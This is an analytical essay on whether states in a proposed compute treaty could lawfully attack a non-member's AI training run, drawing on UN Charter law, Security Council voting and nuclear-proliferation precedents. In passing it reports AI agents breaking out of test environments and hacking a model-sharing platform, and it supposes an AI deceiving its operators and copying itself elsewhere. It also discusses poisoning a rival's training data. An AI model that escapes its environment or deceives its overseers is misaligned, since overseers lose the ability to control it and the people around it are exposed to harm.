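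An AI acting on its own would also be hard to classify as an attacker. Many states accept that a terrorist group can commit an armed attack, but Graham's manual defines such non-state attackers as persons or groups of persons. Lawyers could extend the definition to an AI that was already attacking people. That would justify force against the AI only once it was attacking, and by then, if the treaty's supporters are right, force would no longer work.

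The harm is also uncertain, because companies have trained many models with as much computation as State N plans to use, and none has caused a catastrophe. Better algorithms might make State N's model much more capable than those, but the members would need evidence about this particular run. A government that misjudges the evidence and strikes has used force unlawfully, and State N could defend itself.

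The last-window test suits Article XII best, but it requires both that a state has committed to an attack and that there will be no later chance to prevent the harm. Each of the main fears about ASI meets only one of these requirements. If the members fear that State N will use its AI to attack or dominate other countries, State N might intend an attack, but it would still have to decide to launch one after training ended, so other governments would probably have a later chance to stop it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the related point that a state that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, would have to use it before gaining any power from it. If the members instead fear that the AI will escape, there may be no later chance to stop it, but nobody in State N has committed to an attack.

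### The reply that waiting leaves no defence

Supporters of Article XII have a good reply to much of this. The rules on self-defence rest on the assumption that a country can survive the first attack, or at least see it coming, and then respond. If an ASI could disable its opponents before they knew it was hostile, their last chance to defend themselves would come during its training or even earlier. A right of self-defence that began only after that would protect nobody. On this view, State N's intent is irrelevant, because its ASI could kill people whether or not the state meant it to.

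Diplomats and scientists made a similar argument about nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima. Graham cites a 1946 American report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write, as arguing that "armed attack" should now include certain steps taken before an atomic bomb is dropped. Later that year the UN's Atomic Energy Commission suggested that a violation of atomic controls might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defense under Article 51. The Commission was considering violations by members of a proposed treaty, which governments never concluded. The precedent fits a member that cheats on a compute treaty better than it fits State N, because the cheating member has at least hidden something it promised not to do.

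The reply is a strong answer to the view that a state must wait to be attacked before defending itself. It is a much weaker defence of Article XII, because every state has a right to self-defence, whether or not it has signed a compute treaty. American and Chinese companies already train models far above the draft's limits. If a large training run is enough to trigger self-defence, any government that sincerely feared ASI could lawfully bomb data centers in Virginia or Inner Mongolia today. Few supporters of the treaty would accept that, and neither would the United States or China, the two countries meant to lead it.

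A narrower version would be easier to defend. The members might have strong evidence that State N's own tests had shown an AI deceiving its operators and trying to copy itself elsewhere, that State N meant to continue anyway, and that only force would stop it in time. Some lawyers would probably stretch the last-window test to cover this case by accepting State N's determination to continue in place of a plan to attack. That would be a new rule, and it would depend on facts about one AI system, whereas Article XII applies the same FLOP threshold to every system.

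### Legal writing on attacks against AI projects

In their chapter *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023), the American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development, mainly through cyber operations against the data China uses to train its models. In a 2024 summary of the chapter, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack. The United States therefore could not respond in self-defence.

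Their conclusion carries some weight because they were looking for lawful ways to slow China down and found some. They think secretly corrupting training data would probably not count as force, so it would not need justification under Article 51. It might still be an unlawful intervention if it coerced China in matters China has a right to decide for itself. They also doubt that AI research usually wrongs the United States in a way that would permit countermeasures.

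Treaty members could likewise try to spoil State N's training run by corrupting its data, without bombing anything. This method would be awkward for members who fear the resulting AI, because they could not be sure what a model trained on corrupted data would do.

Corn and Jensen's argument does not depend on how much is at stake. A supporter of the treaty could object that they were writing about rivalry between two powers and did not consider human extinction. But research is not an attack, and a larger danger does not make it one, although the danger might persuade governments to change the law.

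In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that international law leaves too many decisions about disruptive military technology to defence contractors and commanders in the years before a war, and proposes a legal framework for that period. Such a framework might give State N duties while it was still building its data center, but those duties would not give other states a right to bomb it.

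Lawyers discussing actual attacks on data centers have so far focused on the law of armed conflict. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, discuss reports from March 2026 that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The law of armed conflict determines which buildings an army may target once a war has begun. It does not authorize starting a war, so it cannot justify attacking State N in peacetime.

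CNAS, an American think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If officials come to see such an intervention as an ordinary policy option, they may want a legal theory that permits it. Article XII offers one, but China could use it just as easily.

### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council could avoid most of these difficulties because it can act without an armed attack. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it may act once it finds a threat to the peace, and it has broad discretion to decide what counts as one. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. It could make the same finding about State N's training run without proving that State N intended harm or had broken any rule.

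The Council could then use Article 40, which covers provisional measures, to call on State N to pause the run while experts examined it. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications with a country. Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers that those measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate. The Council does not have to try sanctions first, which would matter in a case that lasts 29 days.

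The Charter's drafters expected governments to place troops at the Council's disposal, but governments never made the agreements this required. The Council instead authorizes willing states to use force, as it did in November 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A resolution on State N would probably authorize the treaty's members to disable a named data center by "all necessary means", the phrase the Council used in 1990.

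Under Article 25, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that these decisions bind even members that voted against them or were not on the Council. State N could not object that computing on its territory is a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which protects domestic affairs from the UN, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. The third-party rule does not exempt State N either, because it accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN.

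The Security Council has started to treat advanced AI as part of its work. On September 23, 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A UN scientific panel had just described how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibilities.

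Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the panel, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). His warning would support a finding under Article 39. It would support a claim of self-defence much less, because he was describing a general danger from AI and Article 51 requires a specific attack.

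Two months later, on November 24, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared methods of verifying risks, and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These requests fall far short of a resolution that identifies one country's training run as a threat to the peace.

### Resolution 1540 and rules for every state

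The Council could also impose a rule on all countries before any crisis, as it did in April 2004. After investigators discovered that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. The resolution requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard related materials and to control their export. It bound India, Israel and Pakistan even though they had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

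Several governments objected that the Council was legislating. The Charter tasks it with responding to particular threats, but here it had written permanent rules for the whole world without the negotiation and ratification a treaty requires. India said it would not accept outside standards on matters for its own parliament. Pakistan, then a Council member, doubted that a body whose five permanent members all had nuclear weapons should supervise nonproliferation, but it still voted for the resolution.

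Defenders replied that existing treaties dealt mainly with states and did not adequately cover private groups, that the danger was urgent, and that dozens of governments had spoken in an open debate before the vote. The resolution also let each state choose its own laws. Most governments have since accepted it and reported to its monitoring committee, so the objection to the Council legislating now matters much less in practice. Some lawyers still think the Council exceeded its powers.

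A similar resolution could require every state to license large data centers and stop private companies from training models above 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the drafters copied Resolution 1540 too closely, the new resolution might not cover State N. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity that is not acting under a state's lawful authority. State N could license its company to carry out the run, or have a government laboratory do it, and neither would fit that definition. To close this gap, the Council would have to restrict governments' own AI projects, including those of its permanent members.

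Resolution 1540 would be an even worse model for Protective Actions. China got a reference to intercepting shipments removed from the draft. Britain, a sponsor, assured other governments that the text did not authorize enforcement against any state and that enforcement would require a new Council decision. A similar AI resolution would impose a binding duty on State N, but treaty members would still have to return to the Council for permission to bomb it.

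### Counting the votes

Any of the five permanent members could veto a resolution on either subject. If one of them abstains, the resolution can still pass, but more of the nine votes it needs must come from the ten elected members.

| Votes of the five permanent members | Votes needed from the ten elected members |
|---|---|
| All five in favor | 4 |
| Russia abstains, the other four in favor | 5 |
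| United States and China in favor, the other three abstain | 7 |
| Any one of the five against | The resolution fails |

A treaty led by the United States and China would start with the support of two of the Security Council's five veto holders. This would be a major change in US policy. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, report that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council's September meeting that concern about controlling AI was no reason to pause it or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Britain and France were more favorable to common rules. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese account of the same meeting, report that the French foreign minister urged countries to draw up rules within the UN and build a global system of AI governance. If Washington reversed its policy,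 four of the five veto holders might support a resolution, and Russia's support would be the most doubtful.

If State N is Russia, the resolution fails. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII, so Russia could veto the resolution. On February 25, 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. Eleven members had voted for it and three had abstained. A resolution against Britain or France would fail the same way if either stayed out of the treaty and built a large data center.

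A Russian ally would have slightly less protection. Russia vetoed more than a dozen resolutions during the Syrian civil war, so it is willing to accept diplomatic damage to protect an ally. Its officials have also prepared arguments that Russia could use to justify a veto on AI. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) described Russia as worried that the Council would pre-empt work in more specialized UN forums.

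In September 2026, Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy ambassador, complained that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats on the Council, and that its Western members might use it to strengthen their lead in AI (*Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности*, from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, 2026). He wanted decisions by consensus and fair access to the technology for developing countries. A resolution that China also sponsored would be harder to dismiss as a Western plan, but a rule that denies chips to states outside the treaty would be wide open to his complaint about access.

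Still, Russia might not use its veto to protect an ally. If Russia's leaders believed that State N's ASI would kill Russians too, they would have the same reason to stop it as everyone else. They might agree to abstain in return for conditions, such as a Russian seat on the treaty's Executive Council or a last offer to State N. A veto would suggest that Russia either did not believe the evidence or hoped to gain from the project.

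Finally, if State N has no protector, the treaty members would have a realistic route to a lawful attack, but they would still need the votes of four to seven elected Council members, some of which might have AI plans of their own. Russia and China would probably insist on narrow terms because of Libya. Both abstained in March 2011 when the Council authorized force to protect Libyan civilians, and both complained bitterly when NATO's campaign helped overthrow the government. They could demand that a resolution name the target building, exclude ground troops and expire after a few weeks.

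The Council can act quickly enough if it wants to. It authorized force in Libya 19 days after first imposing sanctions, though it took nearly four months to do so after Iraq invaded Kuwait. State N's training run might end before a vote, but governments would probably know about the data center during construction, so the members could put the question to the Council well before the run began.

Because permanent members of the Security Council can veto its resolutions, whether force against State N could be lawful would depend more on its friends than on the danger of its AI. The Council could authorize an attack on a small country with a relatively safe project, but not on a permanent member with a reckless one. The veto also protects the treaty's leaders after an attack. If the United States bombed State N without authorization, it could veto any resolution that condemned the bombing.

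### Why a veto does not transfer the Council's powers

Members that lost a vote in the Council would be tempted to argue that it had failed in its duty and that they could act in its place. Scher and colleagues come close to this view in their notes on Article XII, where they describe Chapter VII of the Charter as an example of international law codifying the idea that states can take protective action for their own security. But Chapter VII gives that power to the Council. The 2006 sanctions on North Korea, their precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, were also a Council decision.

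The Charter contains no rule that transfers the Security Council's power to others when the Council does nothing. Article 53 makes this fairly clear for regional organizations, which may not take enforcement action without the Council's authorization. It would be strange if states that had merely signed a treaty on computing had more freedom than the African Union or the Organization of American States. The UN General Assembly can debate a matter that a veto has blocked and recommend a response, but its recommendation would not bind State N.

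The veto is an intended part of the UN system. The great powers insisted on it in 1945 because they did not want the UN to go to war against one of them, and smaller countries accepted it to have the great powers in the organization. If a majority could act despite a veto, the veto would have no effect in the cases it was designed for, including an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

The International Court of Justice rejected a version of the members' argument when it ruled against Britain's minesweeping in the Corfu Channel case. It held that a right of intervention had no place in international law, "whatever be the present defects in international organization". It warned that only the most powerful states would be able to use such a right. The court would have good reason to repeat that warning if the United States and China led a compute treaty.

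MIRI's draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come before a Protective Action, but it does not require the members to stop if the Council refuses. They could still invoke Article 51 after a refusal, though the failed vote would not strengthen their claim and might weaken it. For example, if the Council had ordered State N to admit inspectors and then declined to authorize force, the members would find it hard to show that bombing was necessary while the inspectors were still at work.

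## What past nonproliferation enforcement shows

Supporters of a compute treaty can also point out that governments have bombed nuclear programs, sometimes without being punished. Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak. The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how to treat countries that pursue a dangerous technology against worldwide norms. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), built bombs and faced severe sanctions. Iran stayed in the NPT, and states that feared an Iranian bomb repeatedly sabotaged its program.

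The NPT, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and bars all other members from acquiring any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects those members' nuclear facilities and can report violations to the UN Security Council. The treaty has no equivalent of MIRI's Article XII, so any force used to enforce it has come from the Council or from states acting on their own. Comparing these cases with State N's requires knowing whether the target had joined the NPT, who authorized the force, and how other states responded.

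### Attacks on members: Iraq, Syria and Iran

On June 7, 1981, Israel, which had not joined the NPT, bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had belonged to the treaty from the start, and France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, under IAEA safeguards. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that without the strike, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost.

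Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It declared Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution. Osirak is an awkward precedent for Yudkowsky because a state outside the treaty attacked a state inside it, and every Council member condemned the attack. Still, Israel faced few consequences. The Council imposed no sanctions, and the United States held back some fighter jets only until August. Ten years later Dick Cheney, then the US defense secretary, thanked the Israeli commander who had overseen the raid.

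The 1991 Gulf War is the only case in which the Council clearly authorized force, but it did so to free Kuwait, not to stop Iraq's nuclear program. American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the war. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that they missed some because the United States did not know the sites existed or where they were. The Council then made disarmament and inspections a condition of the ceasefire, and Iraq accepted.

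Later attacks on Iraq had a weaker legal basis. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at a uranium enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq again in December 1998 and invaded in 2003. They argued that Iraq's breaches of the ceasefire terms had revived the Council's original authorization. Russia and China rejected that argument in 1998, and in 2003 France and Germany also opposed the war. The invaders found no active nuclear program. States attacking State N could not use even this disputed argument, because there would be no earlier Council decision and State N would not have accepted any terms.

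Syria was also a member of the NPT. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor, but President George W. Bush refused because, as he recalled in his memoirs, bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would create "severe blowback". That blowback never came, and few leaders condemned the attack. Fuhrmann reports that some observers took this as a sign that other governments were secretly pleased. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

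Proponents can fairly cite Israel's 2007 bombing in Syria as evidence that governments will sometimes tolerate such an attack, but it is poor evidence that they consider one lawful. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the bombing until 2018, so for more than ten years other governments had no official justification to accept or reject.

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. Russia and China condemned the attacks, while the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

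The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump called for regime change. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the lawyer Davit Khachatryan points out that the United States did not even ask the Security Council for authorization. In their first reactions, Britain, France and Germany urged Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister expressed support.

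Khachatryan, a severe critic of the war, worries mainly about how far its logic extends. If other governments accept that a state may attack because it expects a rival to develop a dangerous capability, and that the attacker alone may judge the danger, he sees no principle that would limit the right to Iran. A compute treaty's members could use such a right against State N. But a new customary rule needs widespread practice and legal conviction, and a few allies' reluctance to criticize the United States falls well short of that, especially when Russia and China object. Unlike Iran, State N has also made no promises that inspectors could measure its conduct against.

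### North Korea after it left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced in 1993 that it would leave, after the IAEA found irregularities at its nuclear plants. The United States seriously considered bombing them. William Perry, the secretary of defense, later said the government had been prepared to risk a war. In 1994 the two countries instead reached a deal that froze the program for some years.

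In January 2003 North Korea again announced that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some governments have never accepted that the withdrawal was valid, partly because North Korea did not give the full three months' notice that the treaty requires. The Security Council imposed no penalty for the withdrawal. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions and demanded that the country return to the treaty. It acted only under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which excludes military force.

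MIRI's example of North Korea supports sanctioning a withdrawing state much better than it supports bombing one. It also shows that the UN Security Council can impose duties on a country that says it has left a treaty. That power came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had accepted when it joined the UN in 1991. The sanctions made North Korea poorer, but it went on to build dozens of warheads.

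### India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they are the best guide to State N's position. India has long objected that the treaty is unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but denies them to others. A compute treaty could face the same objection.

In May 1998 India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Neither country had signed the NPT or the 1996 test ban treaty, so the tests broke neither treaty. On June 6 the Security Council unanimously condemned the tests and urged both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and join the two treaties. It did not act under Chapter VII or order sanctions. The United States, Japan and several other governments cut off aid or loans on their own authority, but Russia and France opposed sanctions. The United States lifted most of its sanctions by late 2001, when it wanted both countries'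 help after the attacks of September 11.

India later got a better deal. Countries that export nuclear technology had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. The group normally refused to supply countries outside the NPT unless they put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. In September 2008 its 45 members agreed by consensus to exempt India from this rule. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, promised to open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection, and repeated its commitment not to test.

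Supporters of the waiver said it brought more reactors under inspection than isolation had. Critics said it rewarded a country for staying outside the treaty and building bombs. Pakistan wanted the same treatment and did not get it. The waiver is an example of how an outsider like State N can accept some duties by agreement without joining. State N might offer to open most of its data centers to inspectors in exchange for chips. MIRI's draft does not allow such a bargain if State N wants to keep inspectors out of one large cluster.

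Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In 1981, the UN Security Council asked it to open its main nuclear site, at Dimona, to the IAEA. Israel did not, and the Council did nothing about it.

| Case | Had the target joined the NPT? | Who authorized force? | How did other states respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Nobody | The Security Council condemned Israel unanimously |
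| Iraq, 1991 | Yes | The Security Council, to free Kuwait | Broad support |
| Iraq, 1993–2003 | Yes | Disputed; the attackers cited earlier Council resolutions | Growing opposition, strongest in 2003 |
| Syria, 2007 | Yes | Nobody | Few objections |
| Iran, 2025 | Yes | Nobody | The G7 backed Israel; Russia and China condemned the attacks |
| Iran, 2026 | Yes | Nobody | Britain, France and Germany avoided the legal question; Australia gave support |
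| North Korea, from 2003 | It had, but announced its withdrawal | Nobody used force | The Council ordered sanctions in 2006 |
| India and Pakistan, 1998 | No | Nobody used force | Condemnation and temporary sanctions; a trade waiver for India in 2008 |
| Israel | No | Nobody; Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 | Calls to accept inspections, without penalties |

### Whether anyone has attacked an outsider's program

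Every state in the table that was attacked to stop its nuclear program was a member of the NPT. The one attack on a non-member's nuclear site came during the 1991 war, when Iraq, a member, fired Scud missiles at Dimona in Israel. Nobody regards that attack as enforcement of the NPT, and according to Fuhrmann the missiles came nowhere near the site.

Governments have considered attacking nuclear facilities in states outside the NPT more often than they have attacked them. Fuhrmann describes Indian plans in the 1980s to work with Israel to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack, then called it off at the last minute. India held back partly because it feared international condemnation. Pakistan considered attacking Indian installations during the same period. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities,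 without either joining the NPT.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a nuclear plant in South Africa, which did not join the NPT until 1991. The United States declined. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona in 1967, before the NPT existed, and Libya looked for partners to bomb Dimona after the Osirak raid. India, which came closest to attacking, had not joined the NPT. None of these plans depended on a claim that the NPT gave its members authority over states that had not joined.

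The threat that other states saw in these countries explains why they were not attacked better than their staying outside the treaty does. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons, and tests statistically what made such cases more likely. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The study found no support for the common belief that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

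A history of violent conflict between the two countries was an important sign of that danger. In the version published in 2010, Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model gave it a coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The coefficient does not translate directly into a probability, but chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero. Other researchers reran the data and code in 2020 and got the same result, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps chose the right cases. Attacks are also rare. Fuhrmann counts little more than a dozen since 1941, many of them during wars already under way.

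The type of government also mattered. According to Fuhrmann, every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear program was attacked was undemocratic, even though democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India built nuclear weapons or considered it. He also notes that Israel never attacked Algeria's reactors, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. Israel did bomb a reactor in Iraq, which was a member of the NPT, while Algeria did not join until 1995.

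These findings suggest that whether anyone attacks State N would depend more on its enemies than on its treaty status. They also make the absence of attacks on outsiders weaker evidence that states respect the law. There have been few such outsiders, and they had foreign support. Israel was close to the United States, as was Pakistan for most of the 1980s, and India was a large democracy with Soviet support. Proponents can therefore say that the record does not prove an attack on an outsider unlawful. But they need a precedent, and the record contains no example of a lawful attack on an outsider.

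### Washington's approach to Moscow over the Chinese bomb

The nearest parallel to State N is China in 1963, before the NPT existed. That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China, which was building its first bomb, refused to join. William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, recalled a year later that President John F. Kennedy had been willing to consider "politically dangerous moves" to make China comply with the treaty. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

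Kennedy thought that a nuclear China would upset world politics intolerably. He told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of the test ban talks was to halt or delay the Chinese program. In April the US military chiefs sent the secretary of defense a list of ways to coerce China into signing, from diplomatic campaigns to sabotage, blockades, conventional air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they warned that China might not keep its word if forced to sign, and that if the United States acted alone, it would risk retaliation and struggle to justify itself to international opinion. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union helped the United States.

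The White House therefore sought Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear program. In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed a private exchange of views to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who changed the subject to an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. In July Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev would not discuss it, saying that he could not isolate China while France also stayed out of the test ban, and that having the bomb would make the Chinese more restrained.

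American officials kept planning without him. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down. By December the military chiefs had a plan for air attacks, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

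Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the strongest arguments against attacking China's nuclear facilities. In a study of October 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could destroy China and China could not do the same to the United States. In April 1964, he judged that an attack might discourage India and Japan from building their own bombs, but would probably delay China's program by only four or five years and could miss facilities that the United States had not found.

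Johnson also asked on what basis other countries might accept an attack on China, a question very close to the one about State N. He thought they might accept one if worldwide arms control agreements existed and China was openly violating them. But he expected China to have tested a bomb before governments could conclude such agreements. France would probably refuse to join them, and the Soviet Union would not single out China unless France took part. He thought foreign opinion would more readily accept an attack in response to Chinese aggression, for example in Laos or Vietnam.

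On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They still wanted to ask the Soviet Union about a joint warning, or even joint preventive action, and Johnson agreed. Ten days later, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy raised the subject again with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either country. China tested on October 16.

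Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the matter. Khrushchev still hoped to repair relations with China and could not risk being caught plotting with Washington against another communist state. President Johnson was also cautious because he was running as the peace candidate and did not want the Vietnam conflict to become a war with China. Robert Johnson's studies had also made the danger look tolerable.

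The test then showed that American analysts had been wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. It used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they had thought was behind schedule. The commando raid that Kennedy discussed would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

In Burr and Richelson's account, the officials weighed foreign opinion, the chance of success and the risk of war, but rarely discussed whether an attack would be legal. Nobody seems to have suggested that the test ban gave its members a right to enforce it against China. The episode is therefore better evidence of how governments weigh the use of force than of what they think the law permits. Proponents of a compute treaty can take some encouragement from Robert Johnson's view that a worldwide agreement might make force against an outsider more acceptable abroad, provided it came before the outsider had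 succeeded. A treaty led by the United States and China would also begin with the agreement between great powers that Kennedy could not get.

During a border conflict in 1969, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities but did not attack. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack in the 1960s would have done far more harm than good, because China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power. China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five states allowed to keep their nuclear weapons. Under MIRI's draft, China, an outsider in 1963, would decide with the United States whether an attack on State N had been justified.

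### The So San and the Proliferation Security Initiative

Governments have also tried to stop weapons shipments to an outsider, which is closer to what a compute treaty's members would do about chips. On December 9, 2002, the Spanish frigate *Navarra* intercepted the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea at the request of the United States, which had tracked it from North Korea. The boarding party found 15 Scud missiles and containers of a chemical used in rocket fuel, all under sacks of cement.

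The missiles belonged to Yemen, which protested that it had bought them for its own defence. The United States let the ship go two days after the search. The White House explained that it had authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to seize the cargo, because international law did not prohibit Yemen from accepting missiles from North Korea. Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* reports that the ship was flying no flag, which is one of the few grounds on which a warship may board a foreign vessel at sea. It also notes that neither Yemen nor North Korea belonged to either of the two international arrangements that restrict missile sales. The United States belonged to one and had just signed the other, but neither gave it any authority over a sale between non-members.

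The release also had political reasons. Yemen was helping the United States against al-Qaeda, and its president had spoken to Vice President Cheney. Washington might have looked harder for a legal argument if the missiles had been going to an enemy. Even so, the world's most powerful navy held the cargo and publicly gave it back for lack of legal authority.

President Bush responded in May 2003 with the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries cooperate to intercept shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. Ahlström (2005) explains in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that the initiative began with eleven countries and is not based on a treaty. Its participants issued a set of principles in September 2003 and promised to act on them only as far as their own laws and international law allow.

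The Proliferation Security Initiative depends on each participant's authority over its own territory and ships. A participant can search vessels in its ports and, within limits, in its coastal waters. It can also board ships that fly its flag and require suspicious aircraft in its airspace to land. On the high seas, normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, so participants promise to "seriously consider" letting others board their ships. The United States has also signed agreements that speed up this consent with Liberia, Panama and other countries with large shipping registers. Britain needed similar permissions to search foreign slave ships in the nineteenth century.

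The best-known success came in October 2003. British and American officials suspected that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship under the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, was carrying nuclear equipment to Libya. They asked the German government for help, and it asked the owner to send the ship to an Italian port. Inspectors searched the ship there with the permission of everyone whose consent was needed, and found centrifuge parts for enriching uranium that were not on the cargo list.

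Ahlström concludes that the Proliferation Security Initiative created no new legal power to seize cargoes related to weapons of mass destruction, and that its participants should have tried to amend the law of the sea. China stayed out because it doubted that the interceptions would be lawful. Even for North Korea, which is under heavy UN sanctions, a 2017 Security Council resolution calls for inspections on the high seas only with the flag state's consent.

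A compute treaty's members could copy this system fairly easily. They could seize chips bound for State N in their own ports and on their own ships, and they could persuade the states that run the main shipping registers to allow boarding. If State N sent its own freighter to collect chips from another outsider, the members would be in the position the United States was in with the *So San*. Once the chips had reached a data center on State N's territory, none of these powers would apply.

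### The reply that one failure may be final

Proponents can accept all this and still argue that the nuclear record is the wrong standard. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that one uncontrolled ASI would be worse than a nuclear war. The NPT has failed several times, and the world has survived because new nuclear powers can be deterred. Governments could tolerate India's bomb and even reward India later. If MIRI is right about ASI, they could not recover from a similar failure with State N.

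This serious difference explains why the treaty's members might want a power that the NPT's members never claimed, but it also weakens nuclear enforcement as a precedent. If ASI is unlike nuclear weapons in the way that matters most, then how governments dealt with nuclear weapons cannot show that they may bomb State N.

Kennedy and Bundy believed that a nuclear-armed China would be an intolerable danger, and they were wrong. Their mistake shows that sincere alarm among well-informed people is not enough to establish a right to attack. The treaty's members would have to show that the danger from State N is real, and that a danger of that size can justify coercing a country that never agreed to their rules. The mistake does not show that MIRI is wrong about ASI, because China's leaders controlled their weapons and feared retaliation, while an AI that had escaped its builders might be under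 no one's control and not fear retaliation.

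## Moral arguments for coercing a state that never agreed

Neither the law nor the nuclear record gives the treaty's members a right to attack State N. They might reply that governments wrote the law with smaller dangers in mind, and that breaking it would be morally right, as NATO's defenders said of its intervention in Kosovo. They would then need a moral argument that justifies coercing someone who has agreed to nothing. Philosophers have offered several, but most are about individuals, so the members would have to show that any argument they use also applies to states.

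### Defence against someone who never agreed

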